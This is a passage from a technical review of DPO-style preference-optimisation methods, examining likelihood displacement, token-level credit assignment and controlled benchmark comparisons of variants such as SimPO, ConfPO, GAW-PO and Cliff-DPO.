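Pipano and colleagues explain the method as DPO with a β that grows when a response becomes less likely and so pulls it back. The weights suggest a different explanation. SquaredPO gives each response a weight of βc(1 − d)e⁻ᵈ. If d is −1 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one, the weights are 5.4βc and 80βc. Their ratio is only 0.07, which favours displacement. However, this gap of 2 has the same effect in the loss as a gap of 57.5 would in DPO. The push therefore fades after much smaller changes in probability than in DPO, which could by itself limit how far the chosen response falls.

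When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on TL;DR for four epochs with each method, SquaredPO still made the chosen responses less likely, but by less than DPO did, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Both methods used β = 0.01, a standard choice for DPO, but β affects the two losses differently. A DPO run with a larger β, or one stopped at the same average gap as SquaredPO, would show how much of the improvement comes from the new divergence and how much from moving the model less.

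## Does DPO assign credit to single tokens?

A judge's label covers a whole response, although often only a few of its tokens made it better or worse. In reinforcement learning, credit assignment means working out which decisions earned a reward. Papers on DPO make two claims about credit assignment that are easy to confuse. The first is that in the finished model, β log [ π / π₀ ] for a single token (the token reward) measures how good that token was. The second is that during training, DPO concentrates its updates on the tokens that decided the preference.

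The loss doesn't support the claim about training, because it multiplies every token's gradient by the same factor βc. The finished model could still have informative token rewards, so the claim about the model needs to be examined separately.

### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive DPO again to justify this reading of token rewards. They treat a response as a series of decisions. At step t, the model has the text so far, sₜ, which begins as the prompt. It picks a token yₜ, which earns a reward r(sₜ, yₜ) and extends the text to sₜ₊₁. The judge chooses between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with each response scored by the sum of its token rewards.

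The derivation then needs a measure of a token's long-term worth. The soft Q-function gives the reward for a token plus everything the best policy can still expect afterwards, with the penalty for leaving the reference model included:

Q(sₜ, yₜ) = r(sₜ, yₜ) + β log π₀(yₜ | sₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁)

V(sₜ) = β log Σ exp( Q(sₜ, y) / β ), summed over all tokens y

V is the value of the text before the next choice, and it is zero once the response has ended. The method is "soft" because V is a smoothed maximum over all tokens, not the value of the best one. The optimal policy is a softmax over Q / β, so a language model's logits can play the part of Q / β. Taking the logarithm of this policy and inserting the formula for Q gives

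β log [ π\*(yₜ | sₜ) / π₀(yₜ | sₜ) ] = r(sₜ, yₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The left side is the token reward. The right side is the token's own reward plus the change it makes to the model's expected future reward. Reinforcement learning researchers call this sum the token's advantage.

When we add this up over a response, every V between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the total reward minus V(x). Both responses start from the same prompt, so V(x) cancels between them, and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes the DPO loss.

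Token rewards can give most of the credit to an early step even when only the final answer is rewarded. Suppose a model solves a problem in two tokens, a step and then an answer. The reference model takes the right or the wrong step with probability 0.5 each. It then answers correctly with probability 0.9 after the right step and 0.1 after the wrong one. The only reward is 2 for a correct answer, and β is 1. V is then 1.43 at the start, 1.91 after the right step and 0.49 after the wrong one. The right step therefore has a token reward of 1.91 − 1.43 = +0.48, and the correct answer after it has a token reward of 2 − 1.91 = +0.09.

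### What the preferences leave open

The example assumes that training has reached the optimal policy. A dataset containing only one pair can't tell that policy from many others. Let the chosen response be the right step with the correct answer, and the rejected one the wrong step with the wrong answer. These three policies all have the same margin and therefore the same loss:

| Policy | Right step | Correct answer after it | Wrong step | Wrong answer after it | Margin |
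|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | +0.48 | +0.09 | −0.94 | −0.49 | 2.00 |
| Changes only the step | +0.57 | 0 | −1.43 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Changes only the answers | 0 | +0.05 | 0 | −1.95 | 2.00 |

The top two policies do not differ in the probability they give each whole response. A second pair that compares the correct and the wrong answer after the right step would distinguish them, because its margin is 2 under the optimal policy and 0 under the one that changes only the step. Typical datasets have one pair per prompt, so which policy the network learns depends on how it generalises.

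Even unlimited data would not reveal the rewards that a judge had in mind for each token, because different token rewards can produce the same preferences. Given any function of the text that is zero at the end of a response, we can add to each token's reward the change that the token makes to this function without altering the preferences or the optimal policy. Training can therefore at best recover the advantage.

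Rafailov and colleagues prove that token rewards of this form can represent any set of Bradley–Terry preferences, but gradient descent may not find the rewards that do. They also observe that every language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, so one can compute token rewards from a badly trained model as easily as from a good one. How well these rewards match the judge's preferences depends on the training data and the optimiser. Rafailov and colleagues say that the data determine how close the learned advantage comes to the true one.

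### What the token rewards look like in practice

The paper's evidence on credit assignment is a figure that colours each token of a summary by its reward. The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on TL;DR, then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors. They changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. The two errors stood out in the figure, while the colours of the other tokens hardly changed. The second error stood out even though the first was already in the context.

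Rafailov and colleagues call this result qualitative, and it has an obvious alternative explanation. Both errors contradict the post, so the reference model must have given them low probability. Low-probability tokens have large logit gradients, and their log-probabilities can change a lot, whereas a token at a probability of 0.99 can gain only about 0.01 in log-probability. A fair test would include correct words with equally low probability under the reference model.

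Other papers found less orderly token rewards. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also coloured the tokens of one preference pair and judged DPO's token rewards imprecise. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of token rewards during a training run. The ranking of tokens by reward size gradually approached the final ranking, but the top 20% at earlier checkpoints overlapped only partly with the final top 20%.

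The Q-function reading also implies that searching for a likely response under a DPO model amounts to searching for one with a high reward. On 256 TL;DR prompts, keeping five candidate texts during generation instead of one raised win rates by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and win rates fell. The gain is consistent with the Q-function reading, but the same search might also help a model without preference training. A run on the SFT model would have shown whether it does.

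Rafailov and colleagues also propose an explanation for likelihood displacement. Averaged over responses drawn from the reference model, the implicit reward equals −β times a KL divergence, so it is negative whenever the two models differ. If the reference model reproduces the chosen responses exactly after SFT, their average log-probability can only go down. In the experiments, that average fell when SFT came first, and the chosen responses' implicit reward stayed positive without SFT. The argument doesn't depend on token rewards and applies to any training that changes the model, so it can't explain why one loss causes more displacement than another. Real SFT also reproduces the chosen responses only roughly.

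### How equal weights can lead to unequal credit

If DPO gives all tokens the same weight, it can assign credit to single tokens only by averaging over many pairs. Suppose every push on a phrase, up in a chosen response and down in a rejected one, has the same size and carries over fully to other contexts. If a phrase occurs in 500 chosen and 500 rejected responses, the pushes cancel out. An error that occurs in ten rejected responses and no chosen ones is pushed down ten times.

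The averaging can also assign credit wrongly. A harmless phrase that occurs in 480 chosen and 520 rejected responses receives a net 40 pushes down, four times as many as the error. Within a single pair nothing averages out, so DPO pushes down the correct parts of a rejected response along with the mistakes. Several methods therefore try to choose or weight the tokens directly.

### Divergence, contrasting models and outside scores

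*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced TDPO, which adds a KL term measured at every token but, despite its name, does not give extra weight to the tokens that decided the preference. At each position, it measures the KL divergence between the reference model's next-token distribution and the trained model's. It sums these values over each response, then subtracts the difference between the two sums (rejected minus chosen) from DPO's margin. The first version, TDPO1, tends to increase the divergence on chosen responses, and TDPO2 restrains it better. In the paper's own tests, both versions got more reward than DPO for a given divergence.

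Later comparisons were less favourable to TDPO. *TGDPO* (2025), which uses existing token rewards to guide a new round of DPO, found that TDPO performed very close to plain DPO. In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) found that TDPO scored lower than DPO on Arena-Hard, with 25.9% against 29.4% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and 23.4% against 25.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Neither method scored consistently higher on their other two benchmarks.

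TIS-DPO does weight tokens, using two models with opposite leanings. One favours tokens with a high reward and the other favours tokens with a low one. *TIS-DPO* (2024) sets the weight of a token to

w = k · exp( μ · clamp( log [ π₊ / π₋ ], L, U ) )

where π₊ and π₋ are the probabilities that the two models give the token, k and μ are constants for the context, and the clamp keeps the logarithm between L and U. With limits of −0.5 and 1.5 and μ = 1, the highest weight is about 7.4 times the lowest. One way to get the two models is to run DPO once normally and once with the labels swapped. The weights then rest on the same reading of log-ratios as rewards, and they inherit its errors.

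Li and colleagues avoid this dependence by asking GPT-4o to score each sentence on five aspects, such as correctness and clarity. They multiply the log-ratios of a sentence's tokens by its score, and compare the best sentences of the chosen response with the worst of the rejected one. With this method, the Qwen model scored 30.3% on Arena-Hard and the Llama model 27.0%, which is 0.9 and 1.1 points more than with DPO. The 95% intervals extend about two points to each side. If weighting tokens equally did serious harm, we would expect a clearer gain from using a strong outside judge to score each sentence, unless its scores were poor.

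### ConfPO: training on uncertain tokens

*ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) selects tokens by the probability that the model being trained gives them, which training already computes. It keeps only the tokens whose probability is at or below the average for the response. The loss is otherwise that of SimPO, with log-probabilities averaged over only the kept tokens. In one of the paper's examples, the model writes "22" as two tokens. The first "2" can be uncertain enough to keep, while the second is easy to predict from the first and is dropped. The method keeps about 40% of tokens at the start of training and 45–49% at the end.

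The researchers chose this rule after finding that less probable tokens have larger gradients, as expected from the factor 1 − p in the logit gradient. Training only on the confident tokens did not improve win rates, although the model learned to tell the two responses apart on those tokens.

They compared ConfPO with SimPO on four models, starting from the same SFT or instruction-tuned versions and training for one pass. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates adjusted for length, and all figures are percentages:

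| Model | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | AlpacaEval 2, ConfPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO | Arena-Hard, ConfPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 27.1 | 28.9 | 13.8 | 16.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 37.0 | 39.1 | 21.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 27.0 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.8 | 49.1 | 32.6 | 32.8 |

ConfPO is ahead in every row, but mostly by small margins. The unadjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates have standard deviations of about 1.6 points. The largest unadjusted gain, from 25.7% to 32.7% with Llama-3-8B-Base, came with answers about 50% longer. The appendix lists the same Arena-Hard confidence interval for ConfPO on all four models, 15.1 to 18.0, which can't be right because one of them scored 32.8.

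A control that trained on the same proportion of tokens, chosen at random, scored 23.3% and 24.0% on AlpacaEval 2 with the two base models. This is worse than SimPO, so training on fewer tokens doesn't help by itself. The control doesn't rule out an effect of scale. Averaging over 40% of the tokens instead of all of them gives each kept token 2.5 times its weight in SimPO at the same β. The uncertain tokens also have much lower log-probabilities, which changes the margin inside the sigmoid. Yoon and colleagues tuned β and γ for ConfPO but ran SimPO with its published settings.

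They also applied the selection to DPO, and win rates rose from 18.1% to 23.3% with Mistral-7B-Base and from 25.4% to 29.4% with Llama-3-8B-Base. These gains are larger, but the DPO figures come from models that SimPO's developers trained and published.

ConfPO's rule also ignores which response was preferred. At the start of training, it would select the same tokens if the judge had preferred the other response. It selects tokens where the model's confidence is low, and these may include both the decisive tokens and many arbitrary choices of wording.

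### GAW-PO: sparing tokens that help the chosen response

The signal in GAW-PO does depend on the preference. Before training, the method computes the gradient of each rejected token's log-probability and takes its inner product with the gradient of the chosen response. It does the same with the average gradient of all chosen responses in the dataset, and keeps the larger of the two products, s. A high s means that pushing the token down would also push down something worth keeping. The token's weight in the loss is

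w = σ( −s / m )

where m is the largest absolute value of s in that response. Chosen tokens keep a weight of 1. To save computation, the researchers measure the gradients only in a small adapter attached to the model, and this still takes 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run.

GAW-PO's token weights vary less than its description suggests. Since s / m lies between −1 and 1, w lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and a token with no alignment gets 0.5. GAW-PO therefore roughly halves the push on every rejected token, with moderate variation between tokens. DPO-Shift with f = 0.5 also halves the push on the rejected response, without assigning credit to individual tokens.

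*GAW-PO* reports tests on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after SFT, using about 209,000 preference pairs, 11 benchmarks and three runs per result. With β = 0.1, the average scores were 39.86 for the SFT model, 41.02 for DPO, 41.34 for TIS-DPO and 41.99 for GAW-PO. IPO, KTO, SimPO and two other token-weighting methods scored between 40.29 and 40.91. However, GAW-PO used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, five times the rate for DPO and TIS-DPO, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the token weights.

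A second experiment used the same learning rate for DPO and GAW-PO and varied β. The two methods behaved similarly at high values. DPO did best at β = 0.02 and lost nearly all its ability at 0.002, where GAW-PO reached its own best score. At that setting the researchers also ran two controls, one with the same weight of 0.489 for every rejected token and one with random weights between 0 and 1. They tried a variant as well that sorts the chosen gradients into two groups and uses each group's average:

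| Weights on rejected tokens, β = 0.002 | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (coding) | Average of the other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.82 | 75.35 | 45.07 |
| GAW-PO with two groups | 46.60 | 63.01 | 44.96 |
| Same weight for all | 45.73 | 62.40 | 44.07 |
| Random | 44.46 | 53.88 | 43.51 |

A single weight for all rejected tokens is enough to prevent DPO's collapse. Choosing the weights by gradient, as GAW-PO does, adds 2.09 points on average, but more than half of that comes from one coding benchmark. That benchmark seems to be unstable at this β, since the two-group variant uses the same principle and loses almost all of the advantage there. The gain averages 1.0 point on the other ten benchmarks, and GAW-PO is no better than the single weight on the four mathematics benchmarks. The comparison with random weights is uneven, because they spread over a range more than twice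 as wide as GAW-PO's.

### Cliff tokens: where solutions go wrong

In mathematics, one can measure how much a token matters without a judge. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) stopped a model after every token of a solution, let it finish 64 times from there, and measured how often the answer was correct. They call a token a cliff if it lowers this success rate by more than 10 points plus a margin for sampling noise. For example, when factorising 1,092, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a second 7 instead of a 3, and most continuations from there failed.

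This success rate means roughly the same as V, the value of the text so far, when only a correct answer earns a reward. A cliff is a token with a strongly negative advantage. The researchers released their rollouts, so one could check the Q-function reading by testing whether a DPO model's token rewards are lowest at the cliffs.

A cliff, meaning a token where the success rate drops sharply, need not be the visible mistake. In one solution by Qwen3-4B, the success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, and neither was the miscalculated number. The rate recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected itself. Methods that flag visibly wrong words may therefore miss the tokens where the success rate drops.

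Ko and colleagues distinguish deterministic cliffs, where the model was almost certain of the token, uncertain cliffs, where the token was its first choice among several plausible ones, and sampled-off cliffs, where random sampling picked a token that was not its first choice. They then trained models with Cliff-DPO, in which each pair consists of two single tokens after the same text. The rejected token is the cliff, and the chosen one is an alternative that kept the success rate up. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on GSM8K, GSM1K and MATH500:

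| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 33.6 | 56.7 |
| DPO on whole solutions | 69.7 | 34.7 | 57.4 |
| Cliff-DPO, deterministic | 69.6 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| Cliff-DPO, uncertain | 71.7 | 36.6 | 60.8 |
| Cliff-DPO, sampled-off | 70.2 | 38.5 | 61.5 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, training on uncertain cliffs updated about 21,000 token positions, compared with almost two million for DPO. Results differed between the types partly because there were fewer deterministic cliffs to train on. With equal numbers, training on uncertain and sampled-off cliffs still gave better results in two models, but in Llama-3.2-1B deterministic cliffs gave the best results on two of the three benchmarks.

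The researchers also measured the probability of cliff tokens in other solutions before and after training. The probability of uncertain cliffs fell by up to 6.61 percentage points. The probability of deterministic cliffs started at 99.9%, and no variant changed it by more than 0.24 points.

In Cliff-DPO, the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, so their logits get the full push of +1 and −1 even when the rejected token is nearly certain. However, this push has little effect on a probability so close to 1. If the rejected token has a probability of 0.999 and the chosen one 0.0005, the rejected token loses 0.0015 per unit step, compared with 0.42 if the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.3. Ordinary DPO has the additional problem of a vanishing gradient, because the rejected response usually reaches such a token in a context of its own. The push on the token's logit is then only 0.001,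 and the token loses over a thousand times less probability than in Cliff-DPO.

Percentage points also understate some changes. In the run with the 0.24-point change, the probability left over for all other tokens roughly tripled, from about 0.13% to 0.37%. For uncertain cliffs in the same run, that probability grew by only a seventh, from 37% to 42%. These are averages over positions, so a few large changes could account for them. Either way, a model that always picks its most likely token will still pick a token with a probability of 99.6%.

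The results for sampled-off cliffs suggest that some of the gains come from changes at positions other than those chosen for training. The three benchmarks in the table use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token and would not have picked these cliffs, so training on them must have helped at other positions. In Llama-3.2-1B, training on sampled-off cliffs lowered the probability of uncertain cliffs by 6.61 points, more than training on uncertain cliffs did.

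### Was equal weighting at fault?

Token weights can improve results for reasons other than better credit assignment. They can weaken the push on the rejected response as a whole, change the effective step size, or add new information about the tokens. Much of Cliff-DPO's gain comes from new information, because its pairs are built from thousands of extra attempts at each solution, and DPO did not use the results of those attempts. Its success shows that labels for single tokens are valuable, but not that DPO made poor use of the labels it had. Scale and tuning could account for part of ConfPO's lead.

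GAW-PO's single-weight control comes closest to isolating the effect of equal weighting, because it uses the same pairs and the same average push. In that comparison, most of the improvement over plain DPO at low β comes from pushing the rejected response less. The choice of tokens adds about one point, except on one benchmark. Equal weighting probably does hurt DPO, but the evidence that it hurts much is weak. The existing controls cover only a setting where plain DPO fails altogether, so a stricter test would use an ordinary β of 0.1 and shuffle GAW-PO's weights among the tokens of each response.

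## Do these effects explain which method performs better?

Papers that propose a variant of DPO often show that it improves the gradient in some way and then that it beats DPO on a benchmark. The higher score may still have another cause, such as more careful tuning. To explain a gap between two methods by an effect in the gradient, one has to establish four things:

1. The methods differ in the effect during training.
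2. The feature of the loss behind the effect also causes the gap in performance.
3. The effect itself changes the quality of the output.
4. The same relationship holds for other methods, models and data.

One claim is that SimPO outperforms DPO because length normalisation limits how much probability the chosen response loses. This is true only if chosen responses lose less probability under SimPO than under DPO, and SimPO no longer outperforms DPO without length normalisation. Models must also write better answers when their chosen responses stay likely, and other length-normalised methods must benefit in the same way.

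### SimPO's lead over DPO

SimPO appeared in 2024 and soon became a standard method to beat. Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, recount that it outperformed DPO and other methods on AlpacaEval 2 without making responses longer, and they credit length normalisation for much of this. They also compared the two methods on preference pairs sampled from each model and ranked by a reward model. These are some of the win rates, in percent:

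| Model and test | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 adjusted for length | 39.2 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 unadjusted | 36.8 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 34.1 | 32.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 unadjusted | 22.2 | 31.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 14.8 | 21.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 adjusted for length | 67.8 | 73.7 |
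| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 unadjusted | 65.8 | 67.4 |

SimPO has a large lead with Mistral. With Llama-3, it leads only after the adjustment for length, and DPO is slightly ahead on Arena-Hard.

SimPO doesn't get these results by avoiding displacement. Gupta and colleagues note that it lowers the likelihood of both responses, and it did so in Yuan and colleagues' runs on TL;DR. It might still lower the chosen response's likelihood less than DPO does, but we can't tell from those runs because their curves for the two methods are not comparable.

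### Eight methods under the same conditions

If two methods differ in their loss, their tuning and their earlier fine-tuning, any of these could cause a difference in their performance. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) kept as much as possible constant. The researchers fine-tuned each base model on the UltraChat dialogues, then trained it separately with eight methods on the same 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs, using the same batch size, optimiser and number of passes. For most methods, they tried at least six values of β and three or four learning rates.

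Two of the methods needed changes to fit this scheme. ORPO and aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) normally combine SFT and preference training in one stage and have no β. The researchers moved SFT into a separate stage and added a β to each loss. In a preliminary test with Llama 3.1 8B, moving SFT out of the loss raised ORPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8%, well below DPO's 23.4%, to 24.1%. In the main experiment, tuning β added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT.

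The next table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two Llama models, win rates on Arena-Hard, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-14B, all in percent. The mathematics models went through SFT and preference training on a separate set of worked solutions. Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) and anchored preference optimisation (APO-Zero) are also variants of DPO.

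| Method | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | 8B, mean of best three settings | Arena-Hard, 8B | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 10.3 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
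| Cal-DPO | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

The top four methods are pairwise, meaning their loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The bottom four are pointwise, with separate terms for the chosen and the rejected response. At 8B, the pairwise methods lead by an average of 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. With Mistral 7B, every pairwise method also beats every pointwise one on both benchmarks.

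Among the four pairwise methods, the best and worst AlpacaEval 2 scores at 8B are only 1.4 points apart, and each score has a standard deviation of about 0.8. ORPO ranks first when methods are compared by their best configuration but last when they are compared by the mean of their best three, so its lead depends on a single configuration.

SimPO beats DPO by 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.5 on Arena-Hard at 8B, but scores lower than DPO at 3B and in mathematics. The comparison may slightly understate SimPO's performance at 8B, because the researchers tried only one learning rate for it at that size.

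The results also don't show that length normalisation explains which method performs better. SimPO, ORPO and ASFT all use it, but on AlpacaEval 2 at 8B, ORPO came first, SimPO third and ASFT last. A direct test would compare one method with and without normalisation, tuning both versions.

The differences were also small on easy and on very hard tasks. When Llama 3.2 3B summarised forum posts, its summaries beat the reference summaries in 90.2% to 92.6% of comparisons with seven of the methods, and in 87.2% with ASFT. When trained on UltraFeedback, the same model scored between 10.3% and 11.4% on AlpacaEval 2 with all eight methods. The ranking also depended on earlier training. ASFT outperformed ORPO and SimPO when the 8B model had been trained on only 3% of the SFT data.

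In other comparisons, too, no variant reliably improved on DPO. IPO, KTO and SimPO all scored slightly below DPO in the tests of GAW-PO on Olmo 3. Gupta and colleagues note that f-DPO, which allows other divergences in place of the KL divergence, performed best with the ordinary KL divergence, which makes it the same as DPO.

### Why tuning makes the losses alike

The weights from the previous section help to explain why the pairwise methods perform so similarly. DPO's best setting for Llama 3.1 8B was β = 0.003, and IPO's was β = 0.001, which gives IPO a target gap of 500. If training widens a pair's gap by 100, DPO still pushes with 85% of its initial strength and IPO with 80%. Both losses weight the two responses equally, and Adam largely cancels the difference in scale, so the two methods make almost the same update on such a pair despite their different formulas. At β = 0.1, the same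 gap would have reduced DPO's push to almost nothing and reversed the direction of IPO's.

This makes the gap between pairwise and pointwise methods harder to explain. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the distinction directly by using the same formula for a response's score in both kinds of loss. With AlphaPO's score, described below, switching from the pointwise to the pairwise loss raised Qwen2.5-14B's average accuracy in mathematics from 29.2% to 31.6%. With a score based on a different divergence, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 28.4%. For the 7B model, the differences were only 0.2 and 0.3 points. These tests isolate the effect of pairing much better than a comparison of eight separate methods.

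Adding the same amount to both responses' scores doesn't change a pairwise loss, because the difference between them stays the same. It usually does change a pointwise loss, which therefore also trains the model to correct the average score for each prompt. The researchers argue that this takes up capacity the model could use to rank difficult pairs. A very small model can't do either task well and a large one can do both, so the gap should be widest for mid-sized models.

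They checked this with a toy network that learned to score invented responses. On half of the prompts, they added a constant to the scores of both responses. Pairwise losses then ranked unseen pairs more accurately in medium-sized networks, but not in larger ones. Without the added constant, all losses did equally well at every size. This result supports the argument, but it doesn't show that a language model with eight billion parameters lacks capacity in the same sense.

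The tuned settings give another reason for doubt. APO-Zero starts with equal weights on the two responses, so its first step points in the same direction as DPO's. At its best β of 0.003, its weights differ by only 19% even when the chosen response has lost 100 in log-probability and the rejected one 300. That is a small difference to explain a gap of 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. On the same pair, DPO would have reduced both weights by 29%, while APO-Zero would have reduced the chosen response's weight by 2% and the rejected one's by 18%. The gap might therefore partly reflect how quickly each method reduces its weights on pairs it has already learned. The best learning rates also differed, at 10⁻⁶ for DPO and 3 × 10⁻⁷ for APO-Zero.

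The pointwise results also fit poorly with the idea that displacement determines performance. When both responses lose probability, methods such as APO-Zero and Cal-DPO give the chosen response the larger weight, which should protect it. Cal-DPO did protect the chosen responses in Mouiche and Bahi's tests on Pythia-410M, but it scored 3.6 points below DPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' controlled comparison. We can't be sure it protected them in that comparison too, because the paper reports divergence from the reference model instead of the chosen responses' log-probabilities.

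### Chosen likelihood and the quality of chat

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) studied whether displacement harms a model's answers. They used two models from Cohere's Command R family, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and trained them with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses until it reaches a threshold. For each method, they tried six settings of its main parameter. They saved checkpoints during training and compared the average log-probability of the chosen responses with the quality of the models' answers to 433 prompts. To measure quality, they used a reward model to compare each answer with one from GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models.

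Answer quality peaked at a moderate chosen likelihood, and a curve with one bend fitted the results about 25% more closely than a straight line for both models. The best checkpoints also did not have the widest margin. For DPO and IPO, very wide margins coincided with declining quality after about 1,000 steps. Shi and colleagues call this likelihood over-optimisation.

However, training time could produce the same pattern. The likelihood of the chosen responses tends to fall during DPO training, so a high likelihood often means that the model has learned little from the preferences so far. A very low likelihood often means that it has trained too long or with too weak a penalty. Quality would then peak at a moderate likelihood even if the likelihood itself had no effect on the answers.

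Shi and colleagues came closer to a causal test by training with DPO plus a supervised term for the chosen response. They combined four strengths of this term with three values of β. When the term barely changed the likelihood of the chosen responses, answer quality barely changed either. Quality sometimes fell when the term raised their likelihood. So keeping chosen responses likely is not enough to improve a chat model, and can make it worse.

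One suggested explanation is that a moderate fall in likelihood helps by making the model's output more varied. Models that assigned a lower likelihood to the chosen responses did use a wider range of phrases. But variety kept increasing after quality had begun to fall, so at most it can explain the initial improvement.

On two sets of short general-knowledge questions, however, accuracy rose with the chosen responses' likelihood. Grading by GPT-4o showed the same trend, so the result did not depend only on how closely the answers matched the expected wording. Less preference training might again explain part of the trend, because it leaves more of the original model intact. The contrast between the factual questions and the earlier result still fits Razin and colleagues' expectation that displacement does more harm when few answers are correct.

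### Keeping correct solutions likely

The best evidence for protecting the chosen response's probability comes from mathematics. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. From these they made 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, each with one solution that reached the right answer and one that did not. They then trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on the pairs using DPO plus a supervised term, the negative log-probability of the chosen solution divided by its length.

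| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on human-written solutions | 63.5% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with the supervised term | 73.1% |

Plain DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen solutions, while DPO with the supervised term raised it. The margin grew in both cases. SFT on the chosen solutions also made the rejected ones more likely, almost as much as the chosen ones. The best result therefore came from raising the chosen solutions while lowering the rejected ones. Doing SFT before DPO did not work as well as adding the supervised term, and starting the combined method from an SFT model did not change its accuracy.

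Dividing by length makes the supervised term weak, as the discussion of CPO showed. For a 200-token solution, the ratio of the chosen weight to the rejected weight starts at only 1.1 and reaches 2 when c has fallen to 0.05. A small extra weight can still reverse displacement when the two gradients are very similar, as the disentanglement band predicts.

Repeating the procedure with new solutions from the improved model raised accuracy to 78.0%, then 81.1% and finally 81.6%. These later gains are not evidence about displacement, because Pang and colleagues did not run plain DPO through the same rounds.

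DPO's accuracy was 11.3 points lower without the supervised term, a much larger gap than those between tuned methods on chat benchmarks. This doesn't prove that displacement caused the lower accuracy, because the supervised term also trains the model directly to write correct solutions, including the opening steps that cancel in DPO. Testing a version of DPO that kept the chosen solutions likely in another way, such as by stopping training earlier, would help to separate the two explanations.

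Plain DPO can also work well in mathematics. In the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 66.8% after SFT to 83.0% without a supervised term. It also had the highest average of the eight methods across the six mathematics benchmarks, at 30.2%. The best β was 0.1, the same as in Pang and colleagues' experiment, and the learning rates were similar. But the Qwen run made about 413 updates on batches of 128 pairs, whereas Pang and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 updates on batches of 16. The models and solutions also differed. The supervised term may therefore be most useful when training is long enough for displacement to build up.

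### Changing the shape of the reward

AlphaPO allows a more gradual test, because a single number, α, changes how the reward depends on a response's probability. Gupta and colleagues define the reward as

r = (β/α) · ( 1 − e^(−αa) )

where a is the response's average log-probability per token. As α approaches zero, the reward becomes βa, which is SimPO's. To see what α does to the gradient, differentiate the reward with respect to the response's total log-probability. For a response of n tokens, this gives (β/n) · e^(−αa).

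A positive α therefore gives extra weight to whichever response is less likely per token. Suppose two responses of the same length have average per-token log-probabilities of −2 and −1. With α = 0.25, the gradient of the less likely response gets 1.28 times the weight of the other. The extra weight helps to raise the less likely response's probability if that response is the chosen one, but pushes it down harder and makes displacement more likely if that response is the rejected one. A negative α has the opposite effects.

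Extreme values of α also change how much each pair affects training. Gupta and colleagues prove that, as α grows, the gradient approaches zero for pairs the model already ranks correctly and grows without limit for pairs it ranks wrongly. As α becomes very negative, the gradient approaches zero for all pairs.

Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained with values of α from −2 to 2, with the other settings unchanged. The chosen responses lost the most likelihood when α was near zero and the least when it was far from zero in either direction. But the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was highest at a slightly positive α and fell on both sides, so the values that best preserved the chosen responses' likelihood did not give the highest win rate.

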